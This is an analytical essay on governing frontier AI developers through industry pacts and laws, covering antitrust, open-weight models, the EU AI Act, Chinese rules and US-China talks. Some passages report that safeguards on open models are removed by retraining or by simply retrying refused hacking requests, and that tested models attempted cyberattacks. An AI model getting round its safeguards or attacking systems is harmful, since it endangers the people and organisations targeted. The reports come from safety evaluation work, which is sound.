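Suppose A, B and C have signed a pact and D, a developer in the same country, has refused. The members can first try to persuade D, which is legal as long as they don't jointly threaten it. Persuasion works best on a company that worries about its reputation or about causing an accident.

Customers and insurers can put pressure on D too. A bank might buy AI only from developers that pass the common test, and an insurer might charge D more or refuse to cover it. This pressure hurts a company that needs sales soon, but has little effect on one that uses its best models internally to build the next ones. Federal law largely exempts insurers from antitrust law where states regulate them, but even they can't legally agree to boycott D.

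The harshest private measure is to deny D computing power. Google sells cloud services and also develops frontier models, so it could turn D away. American law generally lets a company choose its customers if it acts alone and isn't trying to build or protect a monopoly. But if Google agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to refuse D, the three would be running a boycott.

The Supreme Court considered a similar scheme in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). Dress designers and textile makers had agreed not to supply shops that sold cheap copies of their designs. Their guild sent shoppers to inspect stores, audited its members' books, held hearings and fined members who broke the rules. The guild argued that it was protecting designers from piracy, but the Court held the boycott illegal and said the Federal Trade Commission had been right not to hear evidence that it was reasonable. Even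 if copying the dresses was unlawful, the guild had no right to punish it. The Court called the guild "an extra-governmental agency", which would also describe a pact whose inspectors and tribunals controlled who could buy chips.

Later decisions are slightly more lenient toward boycotts. Since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), courts have mostly reserved automatic condemnation for cases where the boycotters have market power or control something their rivals need to compete. Computing power fits that description well. A boycott that D could easily get around would be safer in court but wouldn't slow D down.

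### What a government can do to the same company

A licensing law would bar D from training or releasing a model above a set threshold without permission. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would restrict D in some of the same ways, even for models that D uses only internally.

Liability makes refusing to join a pact more expensive, and the pact itself can strengthen that liability. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent treat the usual practice in its industry as evidence of what reasonable care requires. If A, B and C all test for a danger and D doesn't, someone injured by D's model has a better case. D might still take the chance if the damages could exceed everything it owns, since it couldn't pay more than that.

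A government could also put duties on the companies that supply computing power. Ansari discusses a proposal to make them check who their customers are, as banks must do to prevent money laundering. This suits large training runs, which a cloud provider would hardly overlook. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy roughly 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days at 40% of their top speed. A company that refuses to join but has its own data centres needs no cloud provider, so the duty to report would have to apply to anyone who operates that many chips, including D.

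| Tool | Against a refuser that keeps its model closed | Against a model already available for download |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Legal and cheap, but D can ignore it | Too late |
| Customer and insurer demands | Hurt D's sales | Affect respectable users only |
| Joint refusal of chips or cloud services | Probably an illegal boycott | Same legal problem; private machines still work |
| Licensing | Can stop D's training or release | Too late, though it could have covered publication |
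| Liability | Works if D can pay | Victims may struggle to find the user or blame the developer |
| Duties on computing providers | Reveal large training runs | Reach large hosts only |

### Why published weights are the hard case

A developer that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a faulty safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI points out that the developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. People can then copy the weights, share them and run the model where nobody is monitoring.

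A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but anyone with the weights can often train the refusals away. Retraining isn't always necessary. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, AISI got past the refusals by trying again. Fasano and colleagues defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM's developer, so it has an interest in this comparison. But according to NIST, the US standards agency, American and British government testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

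Open models are cheap to misuse as well. AISI estimates that a long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

A pact to pause after a failed test therefore has little effect on open weights if the test comes after publication. Suppose a model's newly discovered skill causes $1 billion of damage a month, and defenders need twelve months to fix the software it attacks. If the developer discovers the problem after one month, withdrawing a closed model limits the damage to $1 billion, but with open weights the damage reaches $12 billion. A statute has the same weakness, because the European Commission could order a developer to withdraw an open model from the market, but the order wouldn't erase existing copies.

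### What can still be governed

Developers still decide whether to publish a model's weights, and some already delay publication. Zhipu released GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety tests with selected partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November. That left twelve days in which people could use the model while Moonshot could still decide to withhold the weights. A pact or a statute could require an outside evaluator to test models during such gaps and set a score that blocks publication. Two weeks is probably too short, given what Fasano and colleagues found in GLM-5.3 afterwards.

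A developer can also choose what goes into training. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks before the open release so that K3.1 Pro wouldn't extend what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's in-house test of how many real software flaws a model can exploit.

| Model | Tasks solved |
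|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts removed about a tenth of the model's hacking ability, and the model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Much of the skill needed to attack software is ordinary programming skill, so a developer can't remove all of it without ruining the product. Someone with enough expertise could also train the missing material back into the model, though that should take more work than removing its refusals.

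Moonshot did achieve its narrower aim. The cuts kept K3.1 Pro from beating DeepSeek's model and raising the level of hacking skill that anyone can download. But an attacker can use DeepSeek's model instead, so the cuts protect the public much less than they would if DeepSeek had done the same. Open developers are in the same position as the companies in the payoff table and could use a pact of their own.

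Large hosting services are the third place to intervene. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of about 44 high-end home graphics cards. Most people will therefore use a model of this size through a host, which can check its customers and cut off those who attack others. Ansari finds that these outside controls can still work after someone has trained away the model's own safeguards. But the controls are temporary, because models that fit on home hardware match frontier performance within a year or less, according to Epoch AI.

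### How the EU treats open models

The EU AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some of its duties. Their developers don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or supply information to companies that build on the models. They must still have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and explain the model's architecture and use. The licence must also let anyone use, change and share the model. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes Kimi K3's licence as restrictive, so the model might not qualify.

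The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations. The developer then has the same duties as the developer of a closed model. It can argue that its model isn't dangerous despite exceeding that threshold, but it can't use openness as a defence. This is sensible because publishing a dangerous model's weights makes the model harder to control. The Act still allows open release, but the developer must first reduce any risk that it can't reduce after publication.

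People who alter the model are harder to regulate. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training away a safeguard requires far less.

The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models' cyber risks, but it reportedly covers only closed models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

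### The case for open release

Open models support uses that a closed company has no reason to serve or might stop serving. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to anyone, and no supplier can change or withdraw it. Safety researchers can examine the weights directly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal. Neither example needs a frontier model, so a pact could leave both unrestricted.

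Defenders use the most capable open models too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the July breach. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety non-profit, considers this overstated, because criminals can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Both could be right about different victims, since a software company can install a fix overnight, while a hospital may depend on old equipment that is slow to update.

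Supporters of open models also fear that closed developers in a pact would use safety as an excuse to suppress open models. The closed developers have a motive, since Mozilla found in September that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index, at 60% of the price. Anthropic has warned publicly about GLM-5.3, as has OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Mozilla's technology chief writes that Washington debated banning open models but decided against it. If pact members agreed to keep open models off their cloud services, they would be getting rid of cheaper competitors through a boycott very like the dress designers'.

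The warnings could still be true. US government testers separately found GLM-5.3 the most capable open model at hacking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the threat may be smaller than the alarm implies. It cites official tests in which Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But such reassurance goes out of date quickly. On Moonshot's own test, the score rose from 33.3% to 81% between one model and the next, within three months.

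In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his position after "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws. He thinks AI's cyber risks have begun to materialise, but sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. The disclosures don't show how much of the danger came from open models, because closed models can find the same flaws.

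A pact could ease the fear of suppression by comparing each new open model with those people can already download, and objecting only if the new one makes attacks noticeably easier. K3.1 Pro would pass this test according to Moonshot's figures, and the version without the cuts would fail. The pact would have to define "noticeably" with a number, and small increases could still add up. If each developer may beat the previous record by two points, ten releases can add 20.

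Closed developers should accept an equally strict rule on securing their own weights. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can remove its safeguards as easily as someone who downloads an open model, and the developer can't get the copy back. A pact that restricts open release but lets its members guard their own weights badly would protect their sales more than the public.

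## Binding developers in other countries

Most of the best open models come from Chinese developers, and an American licensing law cannot order them to stop. A national law can affect a foreign company only if the company wants something from that country, such as its customers or its chips. A pact can bind a foreign company once it signs, without a treaty between governments.

### Who has signed from abroad

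| Pact | Chinese companies | Other companies from outside the US | American frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Zhipu; later 01.AI and MiniMax | Cohere (Canada), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), Mistral (France), Naver and Samsung (South Korea) | All five |
| China's AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | 17, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei | None | None |
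| Paris Call, November 2026 | None | Black Forest Labs (Germany), Cohere (Canada), Domyn (Italy), Mistral (France), Sakana AI (Japan), Synthesia (UK) | Anthropic and OpenAI |

The Seoul commitments came closest to a global pact, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot don't seem to have joined. Zhipu joined but missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework.

Chinese developers have also made promises to one another, through a government-backed alliance of AI companies. The 17 signatories agreed to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect their data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support safety research. American companies made similar promises to the White House in 2023. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Chinese ones don't include a promise to say when a model would be too dangerous to develop. In July 2025 the state-backed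 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy, published a framework that includes such "red lines", but no company has to adopt it.

The Paris Call is a declaration that governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by President Macron. Official copies list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI. The declaration stayed open to new endorsements, which may explain the extra governments.

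In the Paris Call, developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down their models, "including during training and internal use", so the commitment covers models that release conditions miss. The promise on outside testing is weaker and applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Signatories also promise strict compliance with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Developers in Europe must already obey those standards, and the promise adds nothing in countries that haven't set any.

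Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. China, Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did the US, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. SpaceXAI is not listed as either a signatory or a non-signatory. The Paris Call therefore includes fewer of the major developers than the Seoul commitments did two and a half years earlier.

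### Contracts across a border

Chinese courts could enforce a stronger pact, with fines, against a Chinese member. More than 170 countries, including China and the US, have joined the New York Convention of 1958, under which their courts enforce decisions that private arbitrators make in other member countries. If Anthropic and Moonshot agreed to settle disputes in Singapore, and the arbitrators ordered Moonshot to pay, Anthropic could ask a Chinese court to collect the money. California would have much less chance of collecting a fine there, because courts generally don't enforce other countries' penalties. A Chinese court could still refuse to enforce an award if it thought the award violated China's public policy, and it might object on those grounds to punishing a leading Chinese company for making progress.

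The pact would also have to be legal in every member's country. China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output or the development of new technology, though it has an exception for agreements in the public interest.

Companies can sign a pact without their governments' involvement, but they probably can't let each other's inspectors in without it. An American evaluator inside Moonshot might handle information that Chinese law treats as a state secret. US export law counts showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States, so Anthropic might need a licence before a Chinese evaluator could examine its systems.

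### Reach through the market

The EU AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. A developer places a model on the market when it first supplies it there in the course of business, even for free. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, this includes offering access through a programming interface or publishing the weights in a public repository. If a developer clearly excludes the EU but another company builds the model into a product for Europeans, the other company takes on the developer's duties.

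A developer from outside the EU must first appoint an authorised representative inside it. The representative checks that the developer has written the required documentation, keeps a copy for ten years, and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Open models don't need a representative unless they pose systemic risk.

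A representative gives officials someone to question but doesn't guarantee they can collect a fine. Between 2022 and 2024, privacy regulators in four EU countries fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no office in Europe, more than €90 million. Clearview doesn't seem to have paid. A regulator can more easily cut off a company's access to customers. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator asked DeepSeek what data its app collected, and DeepSeek's owners replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The regulator ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores that week, though Italians could still download the model's weights.

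The threat of losing the European market matters less to a company that earns little there. Suppose a Chinese developer has revenue of $1 billion a year, 3% of it from Europe. A three-month recall would lose it $7.5 million in sales. An American company with revenue of $50 billion a year, a fifth of it from Europe, would lose $2.5 billion. A company can also leave. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, for example, withheld them from people and companies based in the EU.

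If Moonshot trained a model in Beijing and used it only there to build the next one, the AI Act wouldn't apply. The three American state laws have the same limit.

### Reach through chips and technology

Export controls can affect a developer that has no customers in the country imposing them. Since October 2022 the US has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, including chips that factories in Taiwan make with American technology. The controls limit how much computing power a Chinese developer has but set no safety requirements for how it uses that power. A Chinese company would not get more chips by testing its models as carefully as Anthropic does.

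The controls also have gaps. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024. Chinese companies have also rented such chips in data centres abroad. The US tightened the rules again just before President Trump met President Xi in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would strain US-China relations.

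China's commerce ministry proposed export controls of its own on 16 October 2026. They would cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or a programming interface. Until the list is final, companies must register exports of these technologies in advance. The ministry says that one aim is to prevent misuse, but the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. American export rules generally exempt published software too, so neither country's controls do much about a dangerous model once a Chinese developer has published its weights.

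### What Chinese law already requires

Chinese developers have had to follow binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, longer than American developers have. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register the algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this means providers need approval before launch, and several hundred services have been through this process.

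A technical standard sets out how to test the model. The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions and draws a sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from a separate set that it ought to refuse. The standard lists 31 risks, including undermining the state, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. Its 2024 version also directed developers to watch for long-term dangers, such as self-replication and help with biological weapons, but set no passing score for them.

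A Chinese developer therefore needs something like a licence to serve the public, which no American statute requires. But a model could win approval by avoiding forbidden political topics and still be able to break into a hospital's network. The rules also exempt companies that develop or use AI without offering it to the public in China, so, like most Western rules, they don't cover internal models.

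The Chinese government can also act without a specific law. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling about $37 billion of shares, two days before trading was due to begin. If China's leaders decided that a developer should pause, they could probably make it pause within days, but it is uncertain whether they would want to.

### Does restraint at home hand the lead to China?

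Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down because that would help China catch up. The argument assumes that Chinese developers would continue at full speed and catch up before the slowdown achieved anything, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger the slowdown reduces.

Some evidence supports the first assumption. Since 2017 China's official aim has been to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi urged the US and China to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's statement required no sacrifice, so it deserves about as much trust as a chief executive's signature on an open letter. Still, nobody can be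 sure China would refuse a slowdown, because the US hasn't offered one.

Whether China would catch up in time depends on the size of the American lead. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap had ranged from four to fourteen months. In more recent comparisons, the best open models were three to ten months behind. Both sides have unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. A lead of this size would allow a slowdown that delays American progress by several months in total, but probably not by the extra year or two Amodei hopes for.

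The American lead could last longer if Chinese developers slowed down too, even unwillingly. If chip controls kept them to 80% of the usual American pace, for instance, American companies could slow to 80% as well and keep their whole lead. Anyone who supports both chip controls and a slowdown is relying on an effect like this. But the controls have not stopped Chinese developers from staying within a year or so of the frontier, so they may not let American companies slow down by much.

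The last assumption is partly a matter of values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slowdown would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 3 percentage points but raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 15. The slowdown would be worthwhile if the catastrophe were more than five times as bad as the Chinese lead. People who mainly fear losing control of AI would accept that trade, because an escaped model would threaten both countries no matter who had built it. But people who mainly fear that an authoritarian government would use AI to dominate others might refuse.

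Even if all three assumptions are right, they are reasons to oppose only restraints that would cause a delay longer than the lead. Incident reports and embedded evaluators cause little delay. Better security for model weights would even protect the lead, because stealing an American model would let the thief catch up immediately.

Amodei admits China is the hardest dilemma in his plan. In his September essay, he asks democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible". In the November sequel, he rejects stopping or pausing AI development altogether, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the US to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls.

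These two aims conflict to some extent. China would be agreeing to slow down while the US kept it in second place, and few American companies would accept such terms from a rival. The US might instead relax its chip controls in return for restraint that it could verify, but Amodei's wish to maintain the controls seems to rule that out. His caution is understandable, because China could keep the chips after abandoning the agreement.

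### What governments agreed in 2026

The US and China have at least begun to talk. On 20 September, after meeting China's vice premier, He Lifeng, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion. Trump and Xi then met in Washington but did not reach a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

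The U.S. and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version said "AI". This may be only a difference in vocabulary, but it could cause trouble if American officials used the channel only for the most advanced systems while Chinese officials expected reports on ordinary ones too.

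In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the US and China would also exchange methods for testing advanced models. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that neither side has committed to slowing down. A week later, neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A channel is useless if nobody answers, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon.

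At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, BigGo Finance reports. Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement on military decisions goes further than a 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it doesn't restrain the companies that develop AI.

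Other governments have asked for more. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement. An early copy, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists leaders from 20 countries, including Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The leaders want mandatory tests before release, by evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help with verification, and call governments together when AI reaches certain capabilities. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) notes that the US and China are missing. None of the 21 countries is home to a frontier developer, so apart from the EU's market power, the signatories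 have little means of imposing these measures.

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Participants also asked for shared pools of computing power for poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that Guterres suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that the companies that build AI must also be held accountable.

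Guterres can only propose a framework, because the General Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations and the US and China can each veto a binding decision by the Security Council. A year is very short for an agreement with inspections. Ryan recalls that negotiators spent a decade on a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention before the US rejected the draft in 2001. He concludes that governments should start designing verification for AI now. He adds that it must include rivals, as nuclear inspections do, because a group of friendly democracies can't see what happens elsewhere.

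### What only governments can offer

| Tool | A foreign developer that sells abroad | A foreign developer that uses its models only at home |
|---|---|---|
| Pact | Binds it if it signs | Binds it if it signs, but others may be unable to check |
| EU AI Act | Can require tests and recall a model | No effect |
| US chip controls | Slow it down | Slow it down |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | Apply if it serves the public in China | Apply to public services in China, but not to internal models |
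| US–China incident channel | Could carry a warning about its model | Could carry a warning, if its government knows and chooses to send one |

Without a treaty, a pact between companies is the only tool discussed here that could get a Chinese developer to stop training a model on the same terms as its American rivals. The developer would have to want to join, and its government would have to let it. A country's laws can reach unwilling foreign companies, but only through their sales or supplies. Pacts or laws could each achieve a good deal on common tests and incident reports, but a limit on the pace of AI development that Chinese and American developers could both rely on would require their governments' involvement.

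Governments control several things that companies can't promise. They decide whether foreign inspectors may enter a data centre. They can make a limit apply to every developer in the country, including those founded after the agreement. They can also restrain their own armed forces and intelligence agencies, which might otherwise continue the work that companies had stopped. The US could limit chip sales to data centres that admit inspectors, and allow only a few months' supply at a time. A Chinese developer that shut the inspectors out would keep the chips it already had but wouldn't get the next delivery.

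## Putting the two routes in order

Governments could take years to agree on a limit that Chinese and American developers would both trust, whereas companies could start a modest pact within months. This favors starting with a pact and replacing it with a law later, although the pact can also make the law less likely, because legislators who hear that companies are handling the problem may turn to other issues.

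### How a promise can prevent a law

Companies may restrain themselves to forestall legislation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled this for polluting industries. In their model, the companies first choose how much to restrain themselves. The public then decides whether to campaign for a law. If it does, both sides lobby, and the government sets a rule that reflects the pressure from each.

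Suppose each unit of restraint is worth 4 to the public, a law would require 10 units, and campaigning for it would take 12 worth of the public's time and money. The law would bring the public a net benefit of 40 − 12 = 28. If the companies offer 7 units without a law, the public gets 4 × 7 = 28 without campaigning, so it has no reason to start. The companies avoid 3 units of restraint and their own lobbying costs.

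With these numbers, the smallest offer that prevents a campaign is 10 units minus a quarter of what the campaign would cost.

| Cost of a campaign | Smallest offer that prevents it | Public's net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 units | 40 |
| 12 | 7 units | 28 |
| 24 | 4 units | 16 |
| 40 or more | Nothing | 0 |

The companies can ignore the public when campaigning is very expensive. If it is very cheap, preventing a campaign may take so much restraint that the companies would rather fight the law.

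In this example the public nets 28 with or without the law, so the companies' offer doesn't harm the public. Maxwell and colleagues reach an even more favourable result, provided that lobbying by one side doesn't greatly change how well the other side's lobbying works. In their model, companies can't undo restraint they have already adopted, so a law adds to it. Suppose each unit the companies volunteered would raise the total restraint required by a law by a fifth of a unit. The companies would then have to offer 8.75 units to prevent a campaign, and the public would net 35.

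The model also gives some support to an antitrust waiver. A company acting alone is tempted to leave restraint to its rivals, because if their restraint prevents a law, it escapes the law too. Companies that can coordinate are more likely to offer enough restraint to satisfy the public.

But all of this depends on the restraint being permanent. Maxwell and colleagues have in mind measures such as cleaner equipment built into a factory, or a logging company selling an environmental group the right to decide how the company cuts trees. An AI company, by contrast, can quickly rewrite its safety policy.

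Suppose the pact decays from 7 units to 3 once attention fades. The public now gets 12 instead of 28. Campaigning again for a law would be worthwhile at the original cost of 12, because the law would add 7 units, worth 28 in total. The loss lasts only if nobody notices the decay, or if a second campaign would cost more than 28. It might, because campaigners take other jobs and legislators move on to other subjects. A weak pact therefore does the most damage just after an accident, when a campaign is unusually cheap and a similar chance may not come again for years.

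### Evidence from toxic emissions

In the 1998 version of the paper, Maxwell and colleagues tested whether the threat of a law makes companies restrain themselves. They looked at 17 toxic chemicals that American factories could still release without a legal limit. Between 1987 and 1992, emissions of these chemicals fell by 40%.

They measured the threat of regulation in each state by the share of residents who belonged to two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Pollution might itself affect who joins, so they used membership levels predicted partly from other factors, such as education and voting. States with higher predicted membership had lower emissions for each dollar of goods that the main polluting industries shipped. One extra member per thousand residents was associated with emissions about 5% below the average. This effect is modest, since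 the typical state had only about two members per thousand. A general downward trend of about 9% of the average each year explains much more of the fall in emissions.

Maxwell and colleagues also describe a voluntary programme that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in February 1991. It asked companies to cut emissions of the same 17 chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995, and set no penalties. From 1991 to 1994 emissions of these chemicals fell by 42%, while emissions of the other chemicals factories had to report fell by 22%. Companies may have read the programme as a warning that federal rules would follow. They may also have wanted the good publicity the EPA offered, or these chemicals may have been easier to cut.

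The study gives reasonable support to the claim that companies hold back more when a law seems likely. It doesn't show that their cuts prevented any law, or that the public was better off without one.

### How a pact can prepare for a law

Everyone in the model already knows what a good law would require. Nobody knows this for frontier AI, and a pact can help people find out. If members try reporting incidents within 24 hours and find that the reports are mostly guesses, they can switch to 72 hours the following month. A legislature that had written 24 hours into a statute might need a year to change it.

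Assessors also gain experience under a pact. METR and the other embedded evaluators are working out what to ask for and what companies tend to hide. A new regulator could hire some of their staff or copy their methods.

Companies that already follow a rule have less reason to oppose making it compulsory. Suppose a law would cost each developer $100 million a year, and a pact's members already spend $80 million of that. The law would cost each member another $20 million but would cost a rival outside the pact the full $100 million, so members might well support it.

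A pact probably makes it easier to pass a law that copies its terms and harder to pass a stricter one. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, companies that have already made the cheap cuts lobby harder against further ones because those cost more, while the public lobbies less because it has less to worry about.

Some pacts have quickly led to government schemes. On 5 May 2026 the Trump administration announced that several leading developers had agreed to give CAISI, the federal testing centre, early access to their models. According to EY, a consulting firm, an executive order then formalised the opportunity for pre-release review, but it did not make review mandatory.

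### From company policy to statute

Safety frameworks are the best example in AI of a voluntary practice that became law.

| Date | Step | Consequence for a company without a framework |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first one | None |
| May 2024 | 16 companies promise in Seoul to publish one | Bad publicity |
| July 2025 | The EU's code of practice asks signatories to write one | It must show some other way of meeting the AI Act |
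| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | A fine of up to $1 million per violation, if it is a large frontier developer |

The EU's code falls between a pact and a law. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code have a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has the same legal duties, so it gained much less by refusing than it would have by staying out of a purely private pact.

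SB 53 took effect 27 months after Anthropic's first framework, which is fast for legislation. Voluntary practice probably helped, because large developers could not easily call a law unworkable when it mostly required what they had already promised.

But the companies' own promises also limited what the law required. The EU's code kept a version of their Seoul promise to stop when risks are too high: signatories may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. California's legislators made frameworks compulsory but let each company decide whether its framework would ever require it to stop.

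### The White House accord

President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of SpaceXAI and Huang of Nvidia. The text fills one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

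1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during both training and deployment. The company should also make sure that its models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

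The accord covers training, so it applies to models a company never releases, such as the research prototype in the July breach. It also includes Musk's company, which had stayed out of the 2023 commitments. But a developer with excellent controls could satisfy all four layers without slowing down, and the accord doesn't seem to repeat the Seoul promise to stop when risks are too high.

The government announced no penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. A company that lied to its customers about being audited might still face a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission. But Stan reports that the commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines with the companies. He would therefore be suing over a promise he had helped to arrange.

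The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, shows how differently people read this. Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility", as if the matter were settled. Zuckerberg also called it a start, but he had recently advised Trump against a public-private regulator, so he may not have meant a start towards legislation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the accord as leading towards a standard for self-regulation, which he mostly welcomes.

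### Has the accord replaced a law?

Congress was unusually interested in AI just before the signing. Two weeks earlier, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote the industry (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). On the day of the accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

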